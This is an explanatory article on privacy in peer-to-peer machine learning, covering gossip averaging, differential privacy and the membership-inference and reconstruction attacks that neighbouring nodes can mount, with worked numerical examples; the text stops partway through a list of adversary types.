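# Noise-based privacy defences in decentralized machine learning

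## How peer-to-peer training works, and what adding noise to it means

Decentralized learning, also known as peer-to-peer or gossip learning, lets several parties train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data and without a server to coordinate them. Each participant, or node, holds a private dataset and its own copy of the model, and repeatedly exchanges that copy with a few neighbours until the copies become similar. The raw data never leaves the node, but the model depends on that data, so a neighbour who receives a copy can sometimes recover training records from it. Noise-based defences add random numbers to the process so that the messages reveal less about any one record or node while the shared model still learns.

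### One round of training

A model is a list of numbers, called its parameters and written θ. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

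The usual training method for networks without a server comes from Lian and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, divide each round into three steps. First, each node takes a gradient step on its own data. It then sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally, it replaces its model with an average of that model and the ones it received.

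Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so that A is linked to B and D, B to A and C, and so on. The model is a single number θ, and each node holds one record, also a number. The loss is half the squared difference between θ and the record, so the gradient is θ minus the record. All four nodes start at θ = 0, with η = ½.

| Node | Record | Gradient | Model sent | Model after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
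| A | 12 | −12 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 6 | −6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | −6 | 3 | 4 |

The model that fits all four records best is their mean, 6, and after one round the nodes are on average halfway there. But the exchange also leaks data. B receives a 6 from A and, because it knows the starting point and the learning rate, can double that number to recover A's record. A participant like B, which follows the protocol but tries to learn others' data from what it sees, is called honest-but-curious. Real models have far more parameters and real batches have more records, which makes the inversion harder, but it is sometimes still possible. One remedy is to add noise. Another is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that would let B learn the sum of its neighbours' models but not any individual model.

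In federated learning, the better-known arrangement, every participant sends its update to a central server, which averages the updates and sends the result back. Pasquini and colleagues point out that participants in federated learning see only the average, whereas in decentralized learning each participant's neighbours see its individual model.

### The gossip matrix and how fast nodes agree

The averaging weights fit into a table, the gossip matrix W. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's model, and it is zero where the two have no link. In the ring above, the row for A is (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓), and the other rows are the same pattern shifted along. If θⱼ′ is the model that node j sends, the averaging step is

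θᵢ(new) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ′.

*Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Eisen, Dorfman and Levy, 2025) requires W to be symmetric, with rows and columns that each sum to one. Because the rows sum to one, every update is a weighted average. The column sums keep the mean over the whole network fixed, which is why it is 3 both before and after the averaging step in the table.

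If the nodes stopped taking gradient steps and only averaged, they would all approach that mean. This state of agreement is consensus, and the repeated averaging that leads there is gossip averaging. Its speed depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one averaging step scales a particular pattern of values across the nodes. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which everyone agrees. The next largest in absolute value, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that dies out most slowly, and the spectral gap is

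ρ = 1 − |λ₂|.

Eisen and colleagues guarantee that each averaging step multiplies the total squared distance from the mean by at most 1 − ρ. For the four-node ring, the eigenvalues are 1, ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓, so ρ is ⅔. The step reduces the total squared distance from 18 to 2, which is below the bound of 6.

Four nodes are an easy case. On a ring of 100 nodes with the same weights the gap is about 0.0013, and the slowest disagreement needs some 1,750 averaging steps to fall to a tenth of its size. In general 1/ρ grows with the square of the number of nodes on a ring, but only in proportion to that number on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. If every node has a link to every other and all weights are equal, ρ is 1 and a single step brings consensus. Expander graphs are the attractive compromise: few links per node, and yet a gap that stays well away from zero as the network grows. (A reader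 who goes to the original papers should check the convention. Lian and colleagues use the name "spectral gap" for the square of the second-largest eigenvalue, so in their notation a small number means a well-connected network.)

Nodes don't wait for their models to agree before continuing to train. In each round, a gradient step moves the models apart, and an averaging step then brings them closer together. When the spectral gap is small, the models stay further apart, so the nodes compute their gradients at different points and the shared model is worse. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) describes this link between the gap and the speed of convergence as central to all later analyses of gossip-based training. The gap also limits how quickly averaging can reduce disagreement from any other source, including added noise.

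### What an attacker may want to learn

"Leaking data" can mean several things, and a defence that works well against one can be useless against another. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), compares the main kinds of leak.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a node's training data. For example, if researchers train a model on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had the infection. Attribute inference means guessing an unknown field of a record from the model and the record's other fields. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, weight and prescribed dose might try to guess the genetic marker that helped determine the dose.

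In property inference, the attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as what share of a hospital's training records come from one ethnic group. Salem and colleagues give the example of learning what testing environment produced the data behind a malware classifier. Reconstruction recovers the records themselves, as B did on a very small scale when it recovered the number 12. With images, the attacker searches for pictures whose gradient matches the one received, which is called gradient inversion.

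Salem and colleagues describe each attack as a game to measure its success. In the membership game, a challenger draws a training set, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or from the population at large. The attacker sees the trained model and the record and guesses which source the record came from. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the measure is the advantage, 2 × (probability of a right guess) − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

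The baseline needs more care for attribute inference, where a high success rate means little unless we know how well the attacker would have done without the model. If 95% of patients lack the marker, an attacker who has never seen the model can be right 95% of the time by always answering "no".

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the procedure that produces a message, and it holds whatever attack the receiver tries and whatever else the receiver knows. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

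Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, swapping one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. This limit rises to 2.7 for ε = 1 and 55 for ε = 4. Together ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Budgets used in practice are often large. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that the 2020 census release used ε = 19.61, for which the limit exceeds 300 million.

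The δ is harder to interpret. The usual explanation is that ε-protection holds "except with probability δ", but Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that this covers two very different failures. Protection may become somewhat weaker in rare cases, or the secret may be completely revealed with probability δ. A single (ε, δ) pair does not show which one is possible, so the standard advice is to keep δ far below 1 divided by the number of contributors.

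To meet the definition one must know how much a record can matter. The sensitivity of a quantity is the most that a change in the protected data can move it, here measured as Euclidean distance. Gradients have no natural limit, so the node imposes one by clipping. If a gradient g is longer than a bound c, the node shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction:

clip(g) = g · min(1, c/‖g‖).

The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero to every coordinate. The node sets the noise's standard deviation in proportion to the sensitivity.

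In the ring, suppose A clips its gradient of −12 at c = 4, which makes it −4. A different record could have produced +4, so the sensitivity is 8. If A adds noise z with standard deviation 8 and then takes its half-step, it sends 2 − z/2, which is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 4. The opposite record would have given a number centred on −2 with the same spread. To tell the two records apart, B must decide which of two broadly overlapping bell curves a single number came from.

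The picture of two bell curves is itself a definition of privacy, and for Gaussian noise a more convenient one. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1, from one draw. For the Gaussian mechanism, Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that

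μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise,

which gives 8/8 = 1 for node A. Rényi DP, Mironov's alternative, requires the Rényi divergence of a chosen order α between the two output distributions P and Q, which is log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1), to stay below a stated bound; for a μ-Gaussian guarantee that bound is αμ²/2.

What counts as a good μ is partly a matter of judgement. Dong and colleagues describe 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, since at 3 an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to 7%. But in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues consider μ = 1 reasonably good.

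The conversion to the older parameters is exact, but each μ gives a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of conversions. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 2, a μ of 1 to about 4, and a μ of 2 to about 10. The paper uses the same table to show that ε can mislead when reported without δ, since a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

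The privacy budget also depends on how "neighbouring" datasets are defined. Pillutla and colleagues compare replacing a record with blanking it out, so that its gradient becomes zero. Replacing a record can change its gradient from −c to +c, so the sensitivity of the summed gradients is 2c, compared with c for blanking. The same algorithm with the same noise therefore has half the μ under the blanking definition, and two papers may report different budgets for identical protection.

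### Many rounds

One noisy message is not a training run. If a record takes part in T rounds, each with fresh noise and a guarantee of μ, the combined guarantee according to Dong and colleagues is the root of the summed squares, that is

μ(total) = √T · μ.

The rule holds even though the gradients of later rounds depend on the noisy results of earlier ones. It is also tight. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) restates it and notes that no uniformly smaller value would be valid in general. Rényi losses of the same order add up, which gives the same result here, because putting √T · μ into the formula above gives T · αμ²/2.

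If node A has a μ of 1 per round, its total μ after 100 rounds is 10, which gives almost no protection. To keep the total at 1, A needs a μ of 0.1 per round, which raises the standard deviation of its noise from 8 to 80 on a gradient of at most 4. Real training needs less noise because a node averages gradients over a batch. With 100 clipped gradients in the average, replacing one record changes the result by at most 2c/100, so the noise can be 100 times smaller. A record that is left out of some rounds also loses less privacy than √T implies.

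Any computation on a protected output that does not go back to the raw data leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, a property known as post-processing. For example, B can average A's noisy model with others, pass it on or publish it without weakening the protection of A's record. Gossip averaging therefore uses none of the privacy budget. Gradient steps do use it, because the node computes them from its raw data.

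### One record or a whole node

So far the protected unit has been one record. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) defines neighbouring datasets for a network as those that differ in only one record at one node. The stricter alternative lets one node's entire dataset differ.

The right level of protection depends on what each node represents. If each node is a hospital and each record a different patient, record-level protection covers a person. But all the records on a phone usually belong to one person, and hiding any one message does little to protect them when thousands of others show the same habits. Pillutla and colleagues make this point about models that learn from emails and text messages, where they consider protecting the whole user closer to what people mean by privacy.

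For the batch of 100 above, the stricter guarantee takes 100 times as much noise to reach the same μ, because replacing one record moves the average gradient by at most 2c/100, while replacing everything the node holds can move it by the full 2c. Dong and colleagues show that a record-level guarantee of μ weakens to kμ for a group of k records, so extending one to cover a node with a thousand records makes it worthless.

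The unit of protection also determines which attacks the guarantee covers. Record-level DP limits membership inference and reconstruction by definition. It does not limit property inference, because a fact about thousands of records hardly depends on any one of them, and NIST lists several negative results from attempts to use DP against it. Node-level DP applies to facts about a single node's dataset, because the noise has to hide the whole dataset. Facts about the population across all nodes remain exposed, and a useful model would be hard to build if they were hidden.

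### Where the noise goes in

Nodes most commonly add noise to the gradient. In the basic noisy algorithm that Bellet and colleagues describe, each node clips its gradient, adds Gaussian noise, updates its model with the result, sends that model to all its neighbours and averages the models it receives. The noise remains part of the node's own model from then on.

A node can instead add noise to the model parameters just before it sends them. For a single message, this is equivalent to adding noise to the gradient, except that the noise is scaled by the learning rate η, so gradient noise with standard deviation s becomes model noise with standard deviation ηs. The two methods differ over repeated messages if the node keeps a clean copy of its model and adds noise only to the copies it sends. Its own training then goes more smoothly, but every later message contains the old contributions again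 under fresh noise, so a neighbour can average the noise away over many messages.

A node can also add noise to its objective function. Before training begins, it adds a random linear term b·θ to its loss, which shifts every gradient by the same amount b. The classical guarantees for this method assume a convex loss (one with a single valley) and cover only the final, exact minimum. Decentralized training also exposes the intermediate models, and a constant shift gives them little protection because subtracting one gradient from the next cancels b.

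Finally, a node can send different copies to different neighbours. Zip-DL, an algorithm by Biswas and colleagues that Bellet and colleagues include in their analysis, adds different noise to each neighbour's copy and correlates the noises within a round. In the ring, A could send 6 + z to B and 6 − z to D. Each copy alone hides the 6 if z is large enough, and the two noises cancel in the network's mean, so the shared model loses less accuracy. But if B and D compare their copies, they can recover the 6 exactly. The protection a given amount of noise provides therefore depends on what the observer can see. An observer might read every message (local DP), only the messages it receives as another node in the network (network DP), or everything except the random seeds that pairs of neighbours share (secret-based local DP).

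## What a participant can learn from the models its neighbours send

Many proposals for decentralized learning claimed, usually without evidence, that removing the server makes training more private. Pasquini and colleagues were the first to test this claim in depth, studying training that used no noise or cryptography. Their results, and the dispute that followed, show how much leakage a defence has to stop.

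### Membership inference by a neighbour

The experiments used ResNet20, a small image-recognition model, and three standard collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. Each node received an equal random share of the pictures. Some experiments connected the nodes in a torus, where each node has four neighbours. Others used random regular graphs, where each node has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, or the graph of a real social network with 32 members and an average of 5.74 links each.

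A model tends to assign a higher probability to the right label for a picture it was trained on. To exploit this, the attacker runs a picture through the model a neighbour sent, computes a score that is low when the model is confident and right, and classifies the picture as a member of the training set if the score falls below a threshold. Pasquini and colleagues used the best possible threshold and tested equal numbers of members and non-members. Stronger attacks exist, but the researchers wanted a quick way to measure the difference between decentralized and federated learning, and they expected a stronger attack to raise both results by similar amounts.

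Pasquini and colleagues compared a participant who receives its neighbours' models with an honest-but-curious participant in federated learning, who sees only the global model. Decentralized and federated training progress at different speeds, so a comparison after the same number of rounds would mean little. They instead compared the two at equal overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on the training data and on fresh data.

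At equal overfitting, the attacker learned more from decentralized training than from federated training until the nodes' models came to agree, at which point the two leaked about equally. The difference was clearest when overfitting was close to zero, where the attack on the federated model did hardly better than guessing but the attack on the decentralized models could already identify members of the training set. The pattern was similar for a smaller image network and for a model trained on film reviews. Leakage grew when the torus had 64 or 128 nodes instead of 36, and when nodes took two or three gradient steps between exchanges.

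Pasquini and colleagues call the cause local generalization: before consensus, a model carries mostly its owner's data and that of near neighbours. They illustrate it with a chain of nodes, each of which takes an equal-weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models. The node at the end has one neighbour and averages two models, while the nodes further in average three. An update from the fifth node reaches the end of the chain after four averages, with a weight of

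⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/54,

whereas an update from the second node arrives with a weight of ½. Later rounds bring in more of the distant update, but by then every node has taken new steps on its own data. When Pasquini and colleagues tested the end node's model on each node's training set, the loss rose with distance.

On random regular graphs of 36 nodes, membership leakage fell as the number of neighbours per node rose from 3 to 6, 12 and 24. But each extra link also gives an attacker another model to examine, an advantage that Pasquini and colleagues call system knowledge.

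An attacker can subtract the average of the other neighbours' models from the victim's model, which leaves roughly what the victim's own data contributed. Early in training, this works worse than attacking the victim's model directly, because the models differ too much for their average to be a good estimate of what the victim got from others. Subtraction works much better as the models approach agreement, and makes no difference at full consensus. The attacker can judge how far apart the received models are and pick the better method.

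System knowledge can also expose the exact gradient. To compute a neighbour's gradient, the attacker needs that neighbour's model from before and after the step, but receives only the one from after. In the second round on the four-node ring, B starts from 3, the average of the 6, 0 and 3 that A, B and C sent, and its gradient step takes it to 1.5. A receives the 1.5 but did not receive C's model, so it cannot calculate where B started. If A also had a link to C, it could calculate the 3, find that B's gradient was (3 − 1.5)/½ = 3, and deduce that B's record is 3 − 3 = 0.

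In general, an attacker with links to all of a victim's neighbours can recover the victim's gradient in every round, as the server can in federated learning. Pasquini and colleagues then used gradient inversion to reconstruct a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, and the reconstructions were as good as a server's.

A participant who breaks the protocol can also make a victim overfit by sending the victim's own contribution back to it. In the experiments, this increased overfitting fourfold. An attacker who sees the models of all the victim's neighbours can send a model that cancels them out, and so choose the victim's parameters.

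### Nodes that are not neighbours

These attacks reach only direct neighbours, but *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) showed that trusting its neighbours does not make a node safe, even when every participant follows the protocol.

The analysis begins with gossip averaging alone. Suppose the four nodes of the ring, A, B, C and D, only compute the average of their records, which are 12, 0, 6 and 6. A first receives B's 0 and D's 6. One round later, B sends its new value, (12 + 0 + 6)/3 = 6. A already has two of the three terms, so it can calculate C's record as 3 × 6 − 12 − 0 = 6, although C never sent it anything.

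Each message gives the attacker a linear equation whose unknowns are the private values. The coefficients come from powers of the gossip matrix W, which El Mrini and colleagues assume the attacker knows. The attacker collects these equations and solves them by elimination. The nodes it can expose depend only on W and its own position in the network, so the network's designer can identify them before training starts.

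It is hard to tell from looking at a graph what share of its nodes are exposed. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* includes a four-node network in which half the nodes are exposed. Adding a node in one place exposes every node, while adding one elsewhere can sharply reduce the exposed share.

El Mrini and colleagues tested the averaging attack on random graphs of 20 to 100 nodes and on friendship networks from Facebook. A single attacker could typically recover the values of many nodes well beyond its neighbourhood. On the random graphs, the share of nodes exposed rose with the number of links and the number of colluding attackers. In the Facebook networks, the attacker mostly exposed members of its own community, but also some from others. The attacker's number of neighbours was the best predictor of success, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on both kinds of graph. Extra links therefore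 help this attack, although they reduce the membership leakage caused by local generalization.

Training is harder to attack than plain averaging because the gradients change every round, which adds new unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues treat each node's gradient as a fixed part plus random fluctuation, estimate the fixed part by least squares, and recover the data from it. They tested this with a logistic regression model on a network of 15 families in fifteenth-century Florence, linked by marriage, with one CIFAR-10 picture per node. Attackers in most positions, except those at the edge of the network, recovered a large share of the pictures. On a chain of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end, the reconstructions remained informative up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network and handwritten digits, they were accurate up to 26 links away.

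These conditions favour the attacker. Each node held one picture, the attack began when the model was close to convergence, and the learning rates were between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. At higher rates the gradients vary too much and the reconstruction fails. Pasquini and colleagues started training at a rate of 0.1 with batches of 256. So El Mrini and colleagues refute the idea that distance alone protects a node, but their experiments don't measure how often ordinary training would expose nodes that far away.

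The assumption that the attacker knows W is easier to defend. Collaborations between hospitals are usually public, every attacker knows its own row of W, and several attackers working together may be able to infer much of the rest.

A node's influence weakens quickly with distance, but distance hides little because the data that reaches the attacker is still exact. If a value arrives with a weight of 1/54 and the attacker knows all the other terms, the attacker can recover it by multiplying by 54. If the messages contained noise, the same multiplication would make the noise 54 times larger. El Mrini and colleagues therefore expect the accuracy of their reconstruction to depend directly on the variance of any noise that nodes add.

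### Faster mixing and changing neighbours

Pasquini and colleagues kept the links between nodes fixed, but in many peer-to-peer systems nodes keep changing partners. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues examined what difference this makes in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024). They simulated nodes that wake up at different times and exchange models, using data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Purchase100 (shopping records). The simulations had 150 nodes, except those on CIFAR-100, which had 60.

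The attacker in Touat and colleagues' study observes every node's model and uses a confidence score much like that of Pasquini and colleagues. They again set the threshold to its best possible value, which requires knowing the victim's training data, so the results are an upper bound for this kind of attack. Besides accuracy, they report the share of members the attacker identifies while mistaking at most 1% of non-members for members, which would be 1% for random guessing.

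They compared fixed neighbours with a scheme in which a node that wakes up swaps places in the network with a random neighbour. They also compared two averaging rules. Under the usual rule, a node averages its model with each incoming model separately and sends the result to one neighbour. Under their alternative, it waits, averages in one step all the models it has received, and sends the result to every neighbour. Each range below covers the four datasets.

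| Neighbours | Averaging | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, fixed | all at once | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| 2, changing | all at once | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |
| 5 | one at a time | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| 5 | all at once | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |

When each node had two neighbours, changing those neighbours improved both privacy and accuracy. This is an extreme case, because a network in which every node has exactly two neighbours is either one long ring or several separate ones. If the links are fixed, information spreads very slowly or never reaches some nodes. The benefit shrank as the number of neighbours grew. On CIFAR-10, ten changing neighbours gave almost the same result as 25 fixed ones, with 2.5 times fewer messages. The choice of averaging rule mattered less.

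Touat and colleagues attribute the effect to how fast the models mix. In a fixed network, every round uses the same averaging matrix, and after T rounds a fraction λ₂ᵀ of the slowest-shrinking disagreement between models remains, where λ₂ is the matrix's second eigenvalue. When the links change, the matrix changes too, and a disagreement that one matrix barely reduces may shrink quickly under the next. In their simulations of averaging without gradient steps, the second eigenvalue of the combined matrix fell much faster with changing neighbours than with fixed ones.

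Better mixing has limits as a defence. Touat and colleagues planted deliberately mislabelled records, which a model can fit only by memorizing them, and the attacker identified up to 100% of them. Changing neighbours greatly reduced this share on Purchase100 but only slightly on most of the other datasets. So mixing protects the average record more than the unusual records that most need protection.

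Membership inference also became easier throughout training when the nodes' shares of Purchase100 contained very different mixtures of labels, and test accuracy fell from 77.4% to 52.4%. Pasquini and colleagues distributed their data evenly, so their experiments may understate the leakage between nodes with uneven data, such as hospitals that treat different kinds of patients.

When nodes change partners, each model may leak less, but a curious participant receives models from more nodes over time. El Mrini and colleagues point out that this could make networks with changing connections more vulnerable to reconstruction, since an attacker can recover a neighbour's data directly. This added risk does not appear when the attacker is assumed to see every model already.

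### Does decentralization itself protect?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network, whatever its links, protects honest nodes from a fellow participant as well as federated learning does. Their argument has three premises:

1. If some pairs of nodes have no link, the models a participant receives reveal more about their owners than an average over all nodes would.
2. If every pair has a link, each participant receives what a federated server receives and can isolate everyone's gradient.
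3. A participant in federated learning receives only the average over all nodes.

It follows that a decentralized participant always learns more about the others than a federated one does.

The evidence for leakage to neighbours in incomplete networks is good. The mechanism doesn't depend on any particular dataset, and Touat and colleagues likewise found more leakage where mixing was slow. But the comparison at equal overfitting doesn't control for everything that affects leakage. On Purchase100, Touat and colleagues found very different attack success at the same level of overfitting, and leakage from early overfitting persisted even after the models began to generalize better. The gap also closes at consensus, but neighbours that kept a node's earlier models can still attack those.

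In a complete network, the claim about system knowledge is true almost by definition. Few people would build one, since each node would have to handle as much communication as a server. Pasquini and colleagues extend the point to sparse networks by arguing that an attacker who can choose its neighbours can connect to everyone. That is realistic for an open system, but a fixed group of hospitals can refuse new links. Pasquini and colleagues accept that nodes able to recognize trustworthy partners can form secure networks.

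Most of the dispute concerns the choice of a federated participant as the standard of comparison. Ji, Maag and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, object that people often choose decentralized learning precisely because they have no server they can trust. They therefore compare a curious decentralized node with a curious server. Their measure is mutual information, the amount that an attacker's observations reveal about a node's gradient, averaged over all honest nodes. For a network of n nodes and m links, they prove that

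average leakage to a node ≤ 2m / (n(n − 1)) × leakage to a server.

The fraction is the share of possible links that exist. In a torus of 36 nodes, each node has 4 of the other 35 as neighbours, so the fraction is 4/35, or about 11%. This average is low, but the distribution is uneven, because each node's four neighbours still see its gradient in full.

The proof also covers only the gradients that neighbours first send. It leaves out the later averaging messages, which mix in gradients from further away and which El Mrini and colleagues use to expose distant nodes. Over many rounds, a node can therefore learn more than the formula allows.

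Ji and colleagues also compare attackers who see only sums or averages, as they would under secure aggregation. In their ordering, the least leakage of all occurs in federated learning when the attacker sees only the average of everyone's gradients. That is the position of an ordinary federated participant, and a decentralized node without secure aggregation learns strictly more. So their own theorem supports the conclusion of Pasquini and colleagues for the attacker that Pasquini and colleagues had in mind. (Secure aggregation doesn't settle the matter for sparse networks either: *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) concerns reconstruction attacks on it.)

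Ji and colleagues' experiments are less decisive than their theorem. With ten nodes and the larger ResNet18 network, they reconstructed pictures most accurately from what a server sees, as their theory predicts. They also criticize Pasquini and colleagues for relying on a single, unreliable membership attack, and they tried two of their own. They scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Federated learning looked less private than decentralized learning under the attack based on gradients, which scored 0.74 against federated learning and 0.54 against decentralized learning, but slightly more private under the attack based on the loss, which scored 0.52 and 0.57.

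Both sides can be right, because they assume different attackers. A sparse network limits what each party sees directly, compared with an untrusted server that sees every update. But it also gives ordinary participants access to their neighbours' models, which they would not have in federated learning under a server that everyone trusts.

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim for a different kind of training. Its nodes use methods such as ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which minimize the sum of all the losses under the constraint that neighbours end up with the same model, instead of alternating between gradient steps and averaging. Each link has auxiliary numbers that push the models at its two ends towards agreement. Neighbours first exchange random values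 for these numbers over an encrypted channel, and afterwards send only the changes to them.

Yu and colleagues show that an attacker who controls some nodes and reads all the unencrypted messages can work out an honest node's gradient masked by an added secret constant, the difference between that node's successive gradients, and the sum of the gradients over a connected group of honest nodes. They prove that this never reveals more than centralized training in which the attacker reads every gradient. In tests with 50 nodes and small neural networks, the pictures the attacker reconstructed were consistently worse than in the centralized case. On handwritten digits, randomness with a variance of only 10⁻⁵ was enough to make the masked gradients less useful to the attacker than the differences and sums, with no loss of test accuracy.

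The advantage disappears in simple models. In logistic regression with one record per node, the difference between two gradients is enough to calculate the record exactly. It also disappears when only one honest node remains, because the group's sum is then that node's own gradient. The advantage doesn't extend to the gossip methods discussed so far. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) find in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that these methods are still the most common kind of decentralized training.

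The advantage that Yu and colleagues prove comes from randomness that the nodes add, and the absence of a server alone does not produce it. If the initial random numbers have zero variance, the attacker learns as much as in the centralized case. The network also matters, because the method needs at least as many links as nodes to keep the numbers secret, and a star or a chain has too few. However, each secret constant stays the same throughout training, so subtracting successive gradients removes it, just as it removes a random term in the objective function.

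## Whose view the guarantee covers: local, network and secret-based privacy

Because observers in a network see different messages, the same noise can give each of them a different ε.

Suppose the nodes A, B, C and D want only the sum of their records. A adds noise to its record and passes the result to B. B adds its own record and fresh noise and passes the running total to C, C does the same and passes it to D, and D completes the sum and publishes it. Each node's noise has a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity, Δ. A's record then has this much protection:

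| Observer | Noise that hides A's record | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who reads every message | A's | 1 | 4.4 |
| B | A's | 1 | 4.4 |
| C | A's and B's | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| D | A's, B's and C's | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| The public, who see only the sum | all four nodes' | 0.5 | 2.0 |

D learns slightly more than the public because it can subtract its own noise.

### Central and local privacy, and the gap between them

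All the notions in this section use the same DP inequality and differ in what counts as the output. Under central DP, the output is only the final result, as if a trusted party had collected the data and added noise once. Central DP provides no guarantee against anyone who sees the intermediate messages.

Under local DP, the output is the full transcript, meaning every message with its sender and receiver. Each node must therefore randomize its own messages before sharing them, as *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes. Noise from other nodes doesn't count, because whoever added it can subtract it, so a guarantee against someone who reads every message can still fail against participants who collude. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025), which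 passes a model around a ring, protects against someone who reads every message but leaves collusion out of scope.

Local DP is expensive. Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022), in *Muffliato*, give the cost for averaging n numbers. Gaussian noise with variance σ² has a Rényi loss of αΔ²/(2σ²) at order α, so a budget of ε requires σ² = αΔ²/(2ε). Under local DP, every node adds that much noise, and averaging divides the variance by n. Under central DP, the noise goes on the mean itself, which one node can move by only Δ/n. The best possible squared errors are therefore

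- local DP: αΔ²/(2nε)
- central DP: αΔ²/(2n²ε)

The mean squared error is n times larger under local DP than under central DP. For values between 0 and 1, with α = 2, ε = 1 and 100 nodes, the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under local DP and 0.01 under central DP. Local DP would need 10,000 nodes to reach 0.01. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova et al., 2024) cites lower bounds with the same factor of n for training with strongly convex losses.

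### Network and pairwise network privacy

Researchers have tried to close this gap without a trusted party by assuming that the observer sees or knows less. Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, start from the fact that a participant doesn't see the whole transcript. Let M(D) be the transcript and let O_v select the messages that node v sends or receives. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-network DP if, for all distinct nodes u and v, all datasets D and D′ that differ only in u's data, and every set S of possible views,

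Pr[O_v(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O_v(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

This definition protects all of u's data, but the same restriction on views can also be used to protect single records. If v could see every message, the definition would reduce to local DP.

A single ε has to hold for every pair of nodes. In the running-total example, that ε is 4.4 because only A's own noise hides A's record from B, so the fixed route gains nothing over local DP. Cyffers and Bellet improve on local DP by sending the total to a random node at each step. With enough steps, this reduces ε by a factor of order √n. Their main proof assumes that a node doesn't know who sent it the total or who receives it next. Without that assumption, the gain reaches the same order only after about n² steps.

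Pairwise network DP, introduced by Cyffers and colleagues, replaces the single ε with a function of the two nodes. It requires

D_α(O_v(M(D)) ‖ O_v(M(D′))) ≤ f(u, v),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence. In the running total, f(A, B) is α/2, f(A, C) is α/4 and f(A, D) is α/6. If f is the same for every pair, this is network DP in Rényi form. Cyffers and colleagues designed the notion for Muffliato, an algorithm in which nodes add noise once and then average repeatedly, so that a node usually reveals less to nodes further away.

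### Secret-based privacy

Allouah and colleagues assume an observer who can read every message but doesn't know some of the nodes' random seeds. Each pair of linked nodes first exchanges a seed over an encrypted channel. Both nodes can then use it to generate the same noise, which one adds and the other subtracts, as in the training algorithm DECOR. An algorithm satisfies secret-based local DP if its whole transcript meets the (ε, δ) bound for an observer who doesn't know a stated set of seeds.

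The choice of that set determines the adversary. Allouah and colleagues distinguish four, from weakest to strongest:

1. An external eavesdropper reads every message and knows no seeds.
2. A curious participant reads every message and knows the seeds it shares with its own neighbours.
3. A group of q participants reads every message and pools its seeds.
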